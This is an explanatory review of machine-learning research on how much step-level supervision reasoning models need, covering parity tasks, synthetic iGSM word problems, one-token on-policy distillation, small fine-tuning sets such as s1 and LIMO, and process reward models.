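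The theory averages the "one update" over all possible strings, and Lyu and colleagues used 50,000 strings in an experiment with 16 relevant bits out of 20. With 15 values to grade in each solution, that is at least 750,000 grades. They also restricted the transformer's attention so that each step could read only the previous one, which gave it much of the solution's structure in advance. The comparison is therefore better evidence about which kind of feedback works than about how little is enough.

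With only a final reward, the update is almost the same whichever bits are relevant. Lyu and colleagues prove that the part of the update that depends on which bits are relevant has variance at most M/2ᵈ, where M limits how strongly the weights can affect the output. For d = 50, 2ᵈ is about 10¹⁵, so random variation between samples would hide this difference.

The bound is consistent with the success of answer rewards in the experiments of Tsilivis and colleagues. It averages over all possible choices of relevant bits while holding the model's weights fixed, so it describes a model that has no information about which bits are relevant. Training on worked solutions gives the model that information, and its correct long responses then provide a strong signal.

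The bound also applies only to functions that are as hard to distinguish as parities. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reaches a more positive conclusion for a task in which a model reads the links of two separate chains and has to find the end of the chain that contains a given point. The reward depends only on the final token, but the full title adds the condition "but Only With the Right Data".

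## Word problems: changing a tenth of the written solutions

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small transformers on synthetic word problems and varied only the written solutions. One model trained on solutions that worked out every quantity in the problem, even those the question didn't need. On problems with 15 operations, 40.2% of the solutions it wrote were minimal, meaning they contained only needed quantities. When a tenth of the training solutions were minimal, the figure was 73.9%. The change affected what the model wrote, but other experiments in the study show that written steps can be a poor guide to how a model reaches its answer.

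### Problems with a known structure

The problems come from iGSM, a generator that Ye, Xu and colleagues built to study how models solve grade-school math (*Physics of Language Models*, Part 2.1, 2024). Puduppully and colleagues give a small example: Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. Each estuary has 2 walruses. How many organs does a salt marsh have?

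All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts and every value lies between 0 and 22.

| Symbol | Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | Ilea per manatee | stated | 18 |
| A | Manatees per salt marsh | 3 + w | 21 |
| Q | Salivary glands per manatee | A | 21 |
| m | Organs per manatee | Q + w = 39 | 16 |
| z | Organs per salt marsh | A × m = 336 | 14 |

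The generator stores each problem as a dependency graph, with an arrow from one quantity to another if the second is calculated from the first. Here arrows run from w to A, from A to Q, from Q and w to m, and from A and m to z. No path of arrows leads from the walruses to z, so a minimal solution leaves them out. Neither m nor z is stated in the problem, so the model has to have learned that ilea and salivary glands are both organs and that the total for a marsh is a product.

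A program can use the graph to check a written solution. It confirms that every symbol is defined before it is used, that each step uses the inputs the graph prescribes, that the arithmetic is right, and that the last step defines the quantity in the question. Puduppully and colleagues call a trace valid if it passes every check. Calculating organs per manatee as A + w would fail because it uses A instead of Q, even though both are 21. The program does not check how a step combines its inputs, so a few valid traces end in a wrong answer.

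Each model had 124 million weights, started from random values and trained on problems with up to 15 operations. The models differed only in their training traces, and all used greedy decoding at test time. Memorized solutions can't explain success on the test problems, because there are at least 7 billion solution patterns with 15 operations.

### The effect of a tenth

The raw figures understate the effect, because 37.8% of the test problems with 15 operations contained only information the question needed. Any correct solution to those problems would be minimal. If all the outputs on them were minimal, the model trained on a tenth minimal traces gave minimal solutions to (73.9 − 37.8) / (100 − 37.8), or about 58%, of the remaining problems.

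| Training traces | Unneeded quantities per output | Minimal outputs | Minimal outputs where something could be omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All minimal | 0.00 | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| A tenth minimal, the rest with every quantity | 1.20 | 73.9% | about 58% |
| All with every quantity | 2.45 | 40.2% | about 4% |

If some outputs on the other problems did add something, such as an unstated total, the corrected shares would be slightly higher. By the same calculation, the corrected share rises from about 2% to 50% at 20 operations and from about 2% to 44% at 23, both beyond the training range.

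On problems where something could be left out, the model wrote minimal solutions almost six times as often as it had seen them. This is surprising at first, since greedy decoding usually favours the majority format. In the parity experiments of Tsilivis and colleagues, models under greedy decoding did not produce the long format until it made up about a third of the data.

A likely reason is that the full solutions, which computed every quantity, did so in random order. Suppose one needed and one unneeded quantity are ready to compute, and the full solutions pick between them at random. The needed quantity then comes next in 55% of training traces (half of the 90% that are full, plus the 10% that are minimal), so greedy decoding picks it. After four such choices, only one in 16 full solutions would still match what the model has written. Those make up 5.6% of all traces, compared with 10%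 for the minimal ones, so finishing without the unneeded quantity is then the more probable continuation.

This would also explain why the effect was incomplete. If an unneeded quantity becomes ready only just before the end, the full solutions still outnumber the minimal ones by nine to one, so the model should write that quantity. The margins at each choice are also small. In one example, the mixed model computed an unneeded quantity third, when several needed ones were ready. Puduppully and colleagues did not test this explanation. A good test would be to sample outputs according to the model's probabilities, which should bring the share of minimal solutions closer to a tenth if the explanation is right.

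Training on deliberate mistakes has a similar result. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in Part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, inserted wrong steps into iGSM solutions, each followed by a token that cancelled it. When every step had a 20% chance of such a mistake, the trained model cancelled fewer than 0.3 steps per problem. At 50%, it cancelled about two to four. Ye and colleagues explain that the correct step is still the most probable one at a 20% error rate, and can be even at 50% if the mistakes are spread over many possibilities. Training with mistakes and corrections also made the models more accurate, raising accuracy from 78% to 94% on one of the hardest sets of problems.

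Training used 512 sequences in each of 100,000 updates, so a tenth is about 5 million minimal solutions, all written by a program. The remaining training examples also had complete traces. The result therefore shows how small a share of the supervision has to change to alter the model's written procedure, not how few traces a model needs.

Puduppully and colleagues tested no share between zero and a tenth, but a related experiment suggests that much smaller shares can matter when reinforcement learning follows. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million weights on similar problems. Most were about one kind of setting, such as animals in a zoo, and a small share were two-operation problems about another. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on both settings equally.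 The models learned to solve problems about the second setting with up to 20 operations when it had made up 1% of the earlier data, but not when it had made up 0.1%. The two-operation problems introduced the setting's vocabulary as well as its solutions, so the threshold doesn't apply to the steps alone.

### Scrambled traces and traces from other problems

Minimal solutions and solutions with every quantity are both valid, but Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on invalid traces. In one set of experiments, they shuffled the tokens in the opening sentences of each trace, which kept the names and numbers but made the text unreadable as a calculation. In another, they gave each problem a trace from an unrelated problem. They also trained one model on answers alone.

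| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and minimal | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| All scrambled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
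| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The figures are percentages of correct answers. A model that always answered 0 would get about 15%, because a single zero factor often makes the final product zero. Two runs of the standard model differed by about ten points at 23 operations, so the small advantage of the lightly scrambled traces there is not meaningful.

No output from the models trained on scrambled or borrowed traces was valid. The models learned to write a scrambled block and then continue with well-formed sentences. But with 10% of sentences scrambled (about 21% of the tokens, because the scrambling always ran to the end of a sentence), accuracy was as good as with valid traces. With 30% scrambled, the model was still far more accurate than one without any trace.

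An invalid trace can therefore contain useful intermediate results. In one example, the sentences after the scrambled block used two symbols that the model had never properly defined, but their values, 13 and 22, were correct, and so was the answer. In another, the model used 5 instead of 19 as the value of a symbol from the block, and this error made the answer wrong. The model may have read these values from its own scrambled text or worked them out in its layers while writing it. The checker can't distinguish the two.

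The borrowed traces are weak evidence that the content of the steps hardly matters. The model with borrowed traces got 82% of problems right while writing about something else, but the model without a trace got 88%, so borrowed traces gave no visible benefit. Both averages also depend heavily on short problems. The model with borrowed traces solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with 11 and 20% of those with 15. It probably solved short problems in its layers, without using the trace it wrote, and needed steps about the problem itself for longer ones.

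*Beyond Semantics* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found a more striking result with mazes. Models trained on traces from other mazes did at least as well as models trained on correct traces, and clearly better than those trained on solutions alone. On one type of maze they found a correct path 95.4% of the time, compared with 62.1%. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar mazes changed the layout within a grid of fixed size, whereas harder iGSM problems need more sequential steps. That fits their results, but neither study varied the number of sequential steps in both tasks.

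### Correct answers from invalid steps

The standard model trained only on valid, minimal traces. Its training did not penalize anything in its written reasoning, and such a penalty might have taught it to hide mistakes. Its answers and its steps still became inconsistent with each other on problems longer than those in training.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
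| Correct answers (of 4,096) | 4,047 | 3,410 | 2,376 |
| Correct answers with an invalid trace | 20 | 256 | 750 |
| Share of correct answers | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| Invalid only when compared with the problem | 19 | 200 | 384 |

The last row counts traces in which every symbol is defined and every equation is right, but at least one step does not match the problem, usually because it uses the wrong input. At 23 operations, someone who read only the solution would find nothing wrong with about half of the invalid traces. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which studies language models that check physics solutions, treats a correct answer with an error in its reasoning as the case that matters most for monitoring. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) also found many correct answers with incorrect traces in fine-tuned question-answering models.

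iGSM makes this gap larger than it might be elsewhere because it has only 23 possible values and many zeros, so mistakes cancel far more often than in ordinary arithmetic. At 23 operations, 377 of the invalid traces used a wrong input but had no other fault. In 234 of these, the mistake did not change the value, typically because the wrong input happened to equal the right one. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error.

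The 31.6% figure also depends on how well the model had learned. This model gave both a correct answer and a valid trace on 39.7% of problems with 23 operations, whereas Ye and colleagues had reported 76.8% with the same recipe. If their figure is right, at most 23.2% of their model's correct answers had invalid traces, and probably far fewer. When Puduppully and colleagues trained for twice as long, the share was still 29%.

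Despite the gap, checking the steps would still be a good way to find answers that are likely to be wrong. At 23 operations, the model's answer was right in 94% of cases with a valid trace and 32% of cases with an invalid one. However, a right answer was weaker evidence of sound steps on harder problems.

### Whether minimal solutions show planning

Ye and colleagues had drawn a stronger conclusion from traces in iGSM, that their models plan before they write. The models almost never wrote an unneeded quantity, even on problems longer than any in training. To write a minimal solution, a model has to determine at each step whether a quantity will be needed later.

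Their main evidence came from a probe that predicted from the model's activations, before the first written step, whether the answer depended on a given quantity. It was 99.8% accurate at 15 operations and 94.7% accurate at 23. The probe needed the quantity as an input, so it included a small trainable change to the model's input layer as well as a linear classifier. As a control, Ye and colleagues ran the same probe on a transformer with random weights, where it did much worse. In the trained models, later layers were better at recognizing needed quantities many steps from the question, and deeper models were more accurate than shallow ones of similar size. This is what we would expect if the model traced the dependencies backwards from the question, layer by layer.

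Puduppully and colleagues object that the outputs may be minimal only because the training traces were, as the models trained on every quantity suggest. They also point out that every training question asks about the end of a chain of dependencies, so a model could learn to compute everything leading to that end without considering the question.

To separate these possibilities, they kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity, as Ye and colleagues had done. In the manatee problem, the new question might be how many salivary glands a manatee has. The organ totals are then unnecessary, but the standard model tended to compute them anyway, while it almost never computed the walrus quantities. Among correctly answered problems generated with 20 operations, the share of solutions that computed an unneeded quantity rose from 0.4% to 3.7% when the question changed. In larger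 problems with more irrelevant sentences, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Of the unneeded quantities the model computed, 89–97% were on the chain to the original question's answer, compared with 18–28% of all the unneeded quantities it could have computed.

These errors show that the original chain influenced the model. But even in the larger problems, about 90% of correct solutions to changed questions contained nothing unnecessary. A model that always computed the original chain would have done much worse. The test therefore suggests that the models usually selected the quantities the new question needed, with a bias towards those the usual question would have needed. This conclusion is narrower than the claim by Puduppully and colleagues that minimality "fails".

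Ye and colleagues had seen the same errors and interpreted them as mistakes in planning. When the question came after the problem and their medium-difficulty models wrote an unneeded quantity after such a change, the probe had wrongly marked that quantity as needed in about half to two thirds of cases. Across all quantities, the probe was wrong only 4–7% of the time. This link between the activations and the written steps supports their view in a way that written traces alone could not. It is also compatible with the bias that Puduppully and colleagues found, since a model may represent what is needed imperfectly because it has only seen questions about the end of a chain.

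Neither group tested whether changing the activations would change the written steps. This matters because a probe can predict an output from activations that have little effect on it. Ma and Rui (2026) found this in *Where's the Plan?*, a study of how models complete rhyming couplets. In all three model families they tested, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the end of the first line, but patching those activations had almost no effect on the rhyme in any model except Gemma-3-27B. The other models still relied on the rhyme word itself. A similar test in iGSM could swap activations between two runs that have the same text but different questions, then check whether the model computes the quantities for the other question.

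The same uncertainty applies to the tenth of minimal solutions. The mixed model must distinguish needed from unneeded quantities to some extent, or it could not leave out the right ones so often. The model trained on every quantity might do so too without showing it. Ye and colleagues found that their models represented dependencies among quantities that never appeared in the solutions, even before the question was asked. If the model trained on every quantity also distinguishes needed from unneeded ones, the minimal solutions changed only whether a model uses that distinction when writing. If it doesn't, the mixed model learned an additional computation from them. Running the probe on both models would be a first step towards finding out.

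## Mathematical reasoning trained on one token per solution

Feedback on a single token of each solution can improve a language model's results on competition mathematics. In *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with eight billion weights that initially got 19.3% of answers right. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who studied parity and permutations.) Feedback on one random token per solution raised this to 29.9%, and feedback on the token with the highest reward raised it to 48.1%. Feedback on every token raised it to 47.5%. Unlike the small transformers in most of the earlier cases, this model had already trained on a lot of mathematics, so the feedback may have elicited a procedure it already knew instead of teaching it a new one.

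### A reward for every token

The training method is on-policy distillation. A student model writes a solution, and a teacher model then calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at the same point. The reward for token yₜ is

rₜ = log P_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log P_student(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the problem. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 60% and the student gives it 3%, the reward is log 20, or about 3, and training makes the token likelier. A negative reward makes it less likely. Because the student writes the solutions, it gets feedback on the situations it actually reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes.

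This process supervision is unusual because the reward measures the teacher's preference rather than whether a step is correct. A correct step can get a negative reward if the teacher would have worded it differently.

To reduce the feedback, Liu and colleagues multiplied each token's loss by a mask mₜ, which is 1 for the tokens they kept and 0 for the rest:

L = (1/T) Σₜ mₜ ℓₜ

Here T is the length of the solution and ℓₜ is the loss that raises the token's probability if its reward is positive and lowers it if its reward is negative. One version keeps a random token from each solution. Others keep the token with the highest reward, the one with the lowest, or both. The highest rewards were typically above 3 and the lowest below −16. A reward below −16 means that the student assigned the token a probability at least nine million times as high as the teacher did.

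On average, training on one random token pushes the weights in roughly the same direction as training on the full solution, but with much more noise. The updates don't have to be thousands of times smaller, because the optimizer, AdamW, adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradients.

### Nine pairs of models

Liu and colleagues tested nine pairs of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The table gives the average score on 90 problems from three competitions, with eight attempts at each problem. "Base" models have been trained only to predict text. The "RL" teachers are Qwen3-4B-Base after one or five passes of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

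| Student | Teacher | Student before | Teacher's score | All tokens | One random token | Random 0.1% of tokens | Highest-reward token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B-Base | 4B, RL, 1 pass | 1.0 | 9.8 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| 1.7B-Base | 4B, RL, 5 passes | 1.0 | 15.8 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 4B-Base | 4B, RL, 1 pass | 6.1 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 9.4 | 10.3 | 12.4 |
| 4B-Base | 4B, RL, 5 passes | 6.1 | 15.8 | 16.1 | 10.8 | 11.4 | 16.4 |
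| 1.7B | 4B-Instruct | 8.7 | 46.8 | 26.1 | 15.1 | 23.9 | 28.6 |
| 8B | 30B-Instruct | 19.3 | 59.0 | 49.6 | 37.1 | 49.3 | 49.6 |
| 4B | 30B-Instruct | 19.2 | 59.0 | 47.6 | 32.9 | 48.3 | 44.9 |
| 1.7B | 30B-Instruct | 8.7 | 59.0 | 27.5 | 15.6 | 25.6 | 29.0 |
| 8B | 4B-Instruct | 19.3 | 46.8 | 47.5 | 29.9 | 44.4 | 48.1 |

Training on one random token per solution improved the student in every pair. The gain ranged from 37% to 94% of the gain from training on all tokens, with a median of about half. Training on a random 0.1% of tokens, or about three or four per solution, gave a median of 89% of the all-token gain.

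The last row is the pair from the start of this section, with Qwen3-8B as the student and the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 as the teacher. Its full results were:

| Tokens used | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Mean | Share of tokens | Distance from teacher | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (student before) | 26.2 | 20.8 | 10.8 | 19.3 | – | 0.268 | – |
| All | 66.7 | 44.6 | 31.2 | 47.5 | 100% | 0.184 | 78.2% |
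| One random | 42.1 | 30.0 | 17.5 | 29.9 | 0.039% | 0.253 | 95.5% |
| Lowest reward | 55.4 | 47.1 | 25.8 | 42.8 | 0.026% | 0.213 | 87.3% |
| Highest reward | 63.8 | 50.8 | 29.6 | 48.1 | 0.017% | 1.116 | 90.7% |
| Highest and lowest | 62.9 | 55.0 | 30.0 | 49.3 | 0.047% | 0.319 | 88.1% |
| Random 0.1% | 59.6 | 45.4 | 28.3 | 44.4 | 0.10% | 0.279 | 94.1% |
| Top and bottom 0.05% | 62.1 | 47.5 | 28.8 | 46.1 | 0.12% | 0.254 | 86.1% |
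| Teacher | 62.1 | 48.3 | 30.0 | 46.8 | – | 0 | – |

AIME and HMMT are American high-school competitions. The difference between 48.1 and 47.5 is about four answers out of 720, so it is not evidence that training on one token works better than training on all of them. Liu and colleagues' confidence intervals account for randomness in sampling answers but not for differences between training runs.

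They conclude that some sparse version matched or beat full training in every pair. But they used the test results to pick the best of several sparse versions for each pair, which favours the sparse versions. The second pair is also an exception by mean score, since training on one token, two tokens or about 0.1% of tokens scored at most 5.8, compared with 7.5 for all tokens.

### Fewer updates or less oversight

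The teacher has to score every token to find the one with the highest reward, so that version uses as much oversight as full training and then discards most of it. It saves memory, because the training program no longer has to keep a score for each of Qwen3's 151,936 possible tokens at every position. It saves little time, because the student still has to write as many solutions, which takes up most of the training time.

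The random version is a fairer measure of sparse labels because the developer can choose the position before consulting the teacher. Qwen3-8B was trained for one pass through about 17,000 problems, with one solution each, so the student received about 17,000 token labels. That is less than twice the number of step labels that Uesato and colleagues collected from people.

However, a person could not easily replace the teacher. To judge the chosen token, they would have to read the solution up to that point, which is half the solution on average, and they could not supply a probability. Even a model has to process everything before a token to score it, and the same pass also scores all the earlier tokens.

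### More tokens and lower scores

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of tokens by keeping only those with rewards below a threshold. With Qwen3-4B as the student and the 30B teacher, the results were:

| Share of tokens | 100% | 3.1% | 1.0% | 0.17% | 0.012% | Below 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 47.6 | 45.1 | 46.7 | 48.1 | 39.7 | 21.4 |

The score falls, recovers, and then drops almost to the student's original 19.2. Liu and colleagues describe this as a non-monotonic relationship between the amount of supervision and performance. The final drop is clear, but the initial dip of 2.5 points could be noise. The threshold changes both which tokens remain and how many, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of density.

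Random selection does isolate it, and Liu and colleagues' experiments with random selection show little sign of such a dip. Going from one random token to 0.1% of tokens never lowered the mean score, and going from 0.1% to all tokens lowered it only once, by 0.7 points.

*DIAL-OPD* (2026) provides better evidence that full supervision can be worse. With the number of updates held fixed, a Qwen3-0.6B student learned more from a random 40–90% of tokens than from all of them, reaching 38.4% accuracy with 80% of tokens and 30.2% with all. A small student may be unable to use so much feedback from a larger teacher, but even when the student and teacher were the same size, training on a random 10% of tokens nearly matched full training.

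So few tokens can be enough partly because many give almost the same feedback. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that two positions in a solution may lead to nearly identical weight updates, while other updates are specific to one solution and don't recur. Liu and colleagues suggest that tokens after an early mistake may be especially unhelpful, because the student may never reach that situation again once training has corrected the mistake. Useful feedback can also be noisy. By accounting for this noise, *1% of Tokens Can Be Enough* (2026) matched or exceeded full training in some mathematical and medical settings with 0.1–1% of tokens.

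### Code, Llama and PPO

The approach also worked on programming problems, where Liu and colleagues tested two pairs of Qwen3 models. Training on one random token per solution clearly improved the students. Training on only the tokens with the highest and lowest rewards beat full training when the models had many attempts at each problem. To save time, the researchers evaluated the models on only 50 problems from each of two test sets.

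The results were weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, which improved only modestly when it trained on every token with a 70-billion-weight teacher. Keeping only the lowest-reward token, or the top and bottom 0.05%, worked about as well. The random-token version did not improve the student at all, so the evidence that a few random labels are enough comes mainly from Qwen3. Even feedback on every token did not help Gemma and Mistral models, and Liu and colleagues did not pursue them further.

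The experiments also included PPO, a reinforcement learning method that needs no teacher. It rewards correct answers and estimates how much each token contributed. With one version of the training software, full PPO failed while several sparse versions worked. With a newer version and the same settings, both full and sparse PPO worked, but the sparsely trained models were less accurate per attempt. The first result was therefore probably due more to a software problem than to an advantage of sparsity. Two other methods, GRPO and REINFORCE, give every token in a solution the same reward. In preliminary tests, neither improved the model when training kept so few tokens.

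PPO's token rewards ultimately come from the final answer, so this experiment tests sparse updates under outcome supervision and does not show how little process supervision is enough to change which algorithm a model learns.

### A thousand worked solutions

Two projects from 2025 obtained similarly large gains from about a thousand worked solutions. Both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on traces from stronger reasoning models.

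Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained a model on solutions to 1,000 problems, which raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50.0%. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. They also used budget forcing, which keeps the model from ending its reasoning by appending the word "Wait". This raised accuracy to 56.7% without further training. By their own grading, only 53.6% of the training solutions were correct.

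Training on the full pool of 59,000 problems gave 53.3%, which was not clearly better than training on the selected 1,000. But 1,000 problems picked at random from the pool gave only 36.7%, so the number of examples understates the work involved, which includes selecting them. A much larger collection could still help, since a model of the same size trained on 800,000 examples reached 72.6%.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 800 solutions, and it scored 63.3% on the 2024 exam. They started from tens of millions of problems and kept 2,125 that a strong model solved in only one to three of 32 attempts. They then ranked the solutions by length and by the frequency of words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore". Prior exposure to the 2024 exam can't explain all of the improvement, because the project's code repository (GAIR-NLP, *LIMO*, 2025) lists a score of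 44.6% on the 2025 exam, which was held after the team had assembled an earlier set of 817 solutions.

Both groups believe that the model could already reason and that fine-tuning brought this ability out. Muennighoff and colleagues write that training "just activates it". They present this as a hypothesis, but *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) later described the same result as revealing a latent ability.

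Ye, Huang and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the 817 solutions. It got 10.0% on AIME 2024, while Qwen2.5 got 57.1%. Qwen2.5 had started at 16.5%, so it gained about 41 points, while the older model gained at most 10. This is good evidence that the gain depends on earlier training, though earlier training could also make a model quicker to learn something new.

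These datasets are small only in the number of examples. A solution can contain thousands of tokens, and fine-tuning trains on all of them, so 800 solutions may provide millions of token labels. The random-token experiment used far fewer labels but many more problems.

### Habits that prepare a model for reinforcement learning

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked more closely at what a thousand examples provide. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two models of similar size, both started with low scores. After training on the same rewards for correct answers, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

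Qwen already tended to check its work and abandon failing attempts, but Llama rarely did either. So before starting reinforcement learning, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 solutions that demonstrated these habits.

| Llama's preparation | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Solutions with the habits | Similar to Qwen |
| Wrong solutions with the habits | Same as with correct ones |
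| Empty reasoning, or filler of equal length | About 30–35% |

The filler condition shows extra length alone was not enough. The wrong solutions show that the examples didn't need correct answers, which fits the large share of incorrect traces in *s1*. Reinforcement learning then strengthened checking and backtracking. As in the parity experiments of Tsilivis and colleagues, rewarding answers could amplify a procedure once the model sometimes used it.

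The examples may have taught Llama to combine existing skills in a new way, so calling this elicitation alone would be misleading. Llama could already do arithmetic, but it seldom checked its results and tried another approach. Gandhi and colleagues got a similar improvement by continuing Llama's initial training on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in these habits. A control text without them helped much less.

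Another model counted the habits in the written solutions, so the counts could miss habits that left no trace in the text. Late in training, for example, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. It may still have been checking without writing it down.

### Evidence for a new procedure

Liu and colleagues' evidence that training extended the students' abilities comes mainly from pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. They sampled n = 256 solutions to each problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged

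1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

over all problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k solutions from n. If two of the 256 solutions are correct, pass@1 is only 0.8%, but pass@128 is 75%. Training that merely makes rare correct solutions more common should therefore help a lot at k = 1 and very little at large k.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found this pattern for reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. Trained models did better than their base models with one attempt but worse with many. Distillation, by contrast, could add new reasoning patterns. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite about reinforcement learning, so the limit may depend on how the training presents problems.

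In Liu and colleagues' experiments, training on one random token per solution improved pass@k in all nine pairs, and at k = 128 it beat training on all tokens in three of them. This suggests that the training did more than shift the student towards solutions it already produced fairly often.

But the comparison may underestimate the original students. Liu and colleagues ran them with Qwen3's thinking mode off, so the students wrote relatively short solutions. Correct solutions from Qwen3-8B averaged 1,667 tokens before training and 12,388 after training on the highest-reward tokens, compared with 4,451 for the teacher. Training may mostly have restored long reasoning that the student could already do with thinking mode on. Liu and colleagues did not report how the untrained students performed in that mode. This explanation doesn't apply to the four pairs with base models, where the absolute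 gains were smaller. In two of those pairs, however, the teacher was the same base model after reinforcement learning.

The selected tokens also suggest elicitation. Liu and colleagues inspected the highest- and lowest-reward tokens from the first 20 training steps of a Qwen3-1.7B student. Many high-reward tokens were numbers or mathematical symbols, but others were words that redirect the reasoning, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". Most low-reward tokens were correct but not what the teacher would have written. Only a few were mistakes, such as giving the least common multiple of 15 and 16 as 272 instead of 240. 17,000 labels of this kind seem unlikely to teach a model to solve competition problems unless it already has most of the necessary skills.

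### Distance from the teacher

If the student had learned the teacher's procedure, its token probabilities should have moved closer to the teacher's. Liu and colleagues measured the distance with the reverse KL divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities on solutions written by the student and is zero if the probabilities are identical.

For Qwen3-8B, training on all tokens reduced the distance from 0.268 to 0.184, while training on the highest-reward tokens increased it to 1.116. Both students did about as well as the teacher. The contrast was clearer when Qwen3-4B-Base learned from the teacher with five passes of reinforcement learning. Training on all tokens reduced the distance from 0.441 to 0.005, making the student almost a copy of the teacher, while training on the highest-reward tokens reduced it only to 0.428. The two students still had similar scores, 16.1 and 16.4.

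The improvement therefore did not depend on imitating the teacher. KL divergence also reflects wording, formatting and confidence, so this result doesn't show that the two students used different algorithms. Even two models with a small KL divergence may compute their answers differently.

Training on one random token per solution left 95.5% of the weights in Qwen3-8B almost unchanged, but the remaining 4.5% amount to hundreds of millions of weights, so the share of unchanged weights doesn't settle the question either.

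### What a test of the mechanism would need

Liu and colleagues used neither probes nor activation patching, so all their evidence about the procedure is behavioural. A simple next step would be to let the trained student choose only the few tokens where it differs most from the untrained student, and have the untrained student generate the rest. If these solutions were nearly as accurate as the trained student's, the untrained student must already have been able to carry out the steps, and training mainly changed when it used them. Budget forcing is a crude version of this test, but Muennighoff and colleagues' reported gain came from a model they had already fine-tuned.

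Patching could show whether the same is true internally. A researcher could run both models on the same partial solution and copy activations from the trained model into the untrained one. If copying them at a few decision points were enough to produce a correct continuation, this would suggest that training had changed how the model chooses its next step. If activations also had to be copied throughout the calculations, training had probably changed how the model carries out the steps.

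## Step-level reward: how many graded steps a grader needs, and what its rewards change

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a process reward model, or grader, on about 800,000 human judgments of single steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a small grader on 3,200 solutions marked only as right or wrong overall. It located mistakes much more accurately than one that another team had trained on the human judgments. There is far less evidence on whether rewards from such graders change how the solver, the model that writes the solutions, reaches its answers.

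### Graders trained on human judgments

In their 2022 comparison on grade-school problems, Uesato and colleagues used two graders. One learned from the 9,856 step labels described earlier. The other learned, without any step labels, to predict after each step whether the finished solution would reach the right answer, which a program could check. Because there were so few step labels, the step-trained grader began as a copy of the outcome-trained one.

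The solver wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and a grader's scores were used to choose one. When a solver trained on human-written solutions was evaluated by picking a solution with the most common answer instead, 11.4% of the picked solutions with right answers had at least one faulty step. Choosing with the step-trained grader reduced this to 3.5%, and choosing with the outcome-trained grader reduced it to 4.4%.

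The outcome-trained grader did so well because it had learned to judge steps anyway. Its judgments of single steps matched the human labels 85% of the time but its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model finds it easier to recognize a correct step than to work out the final answer itself. They also warn that this may not hold in other domains, where wrong steps may lead to a good outcome more often than in mathematics.

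Lightman and colleagues moved to harder problems and collected far more labels. People marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral and usually stopped at the first negative one. After quality checks, this left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The grader's score for a solution is its estimate that every step is correct,

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where pₖ is the probability it gives to step k being correct. A ten-step solution with 0.99 at every step scores 0.90. If one of those steps drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.18.

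The grader used this score to choose among many attempts, and it picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent mathematics and science exams, it picked a correct answer for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-trained grader and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

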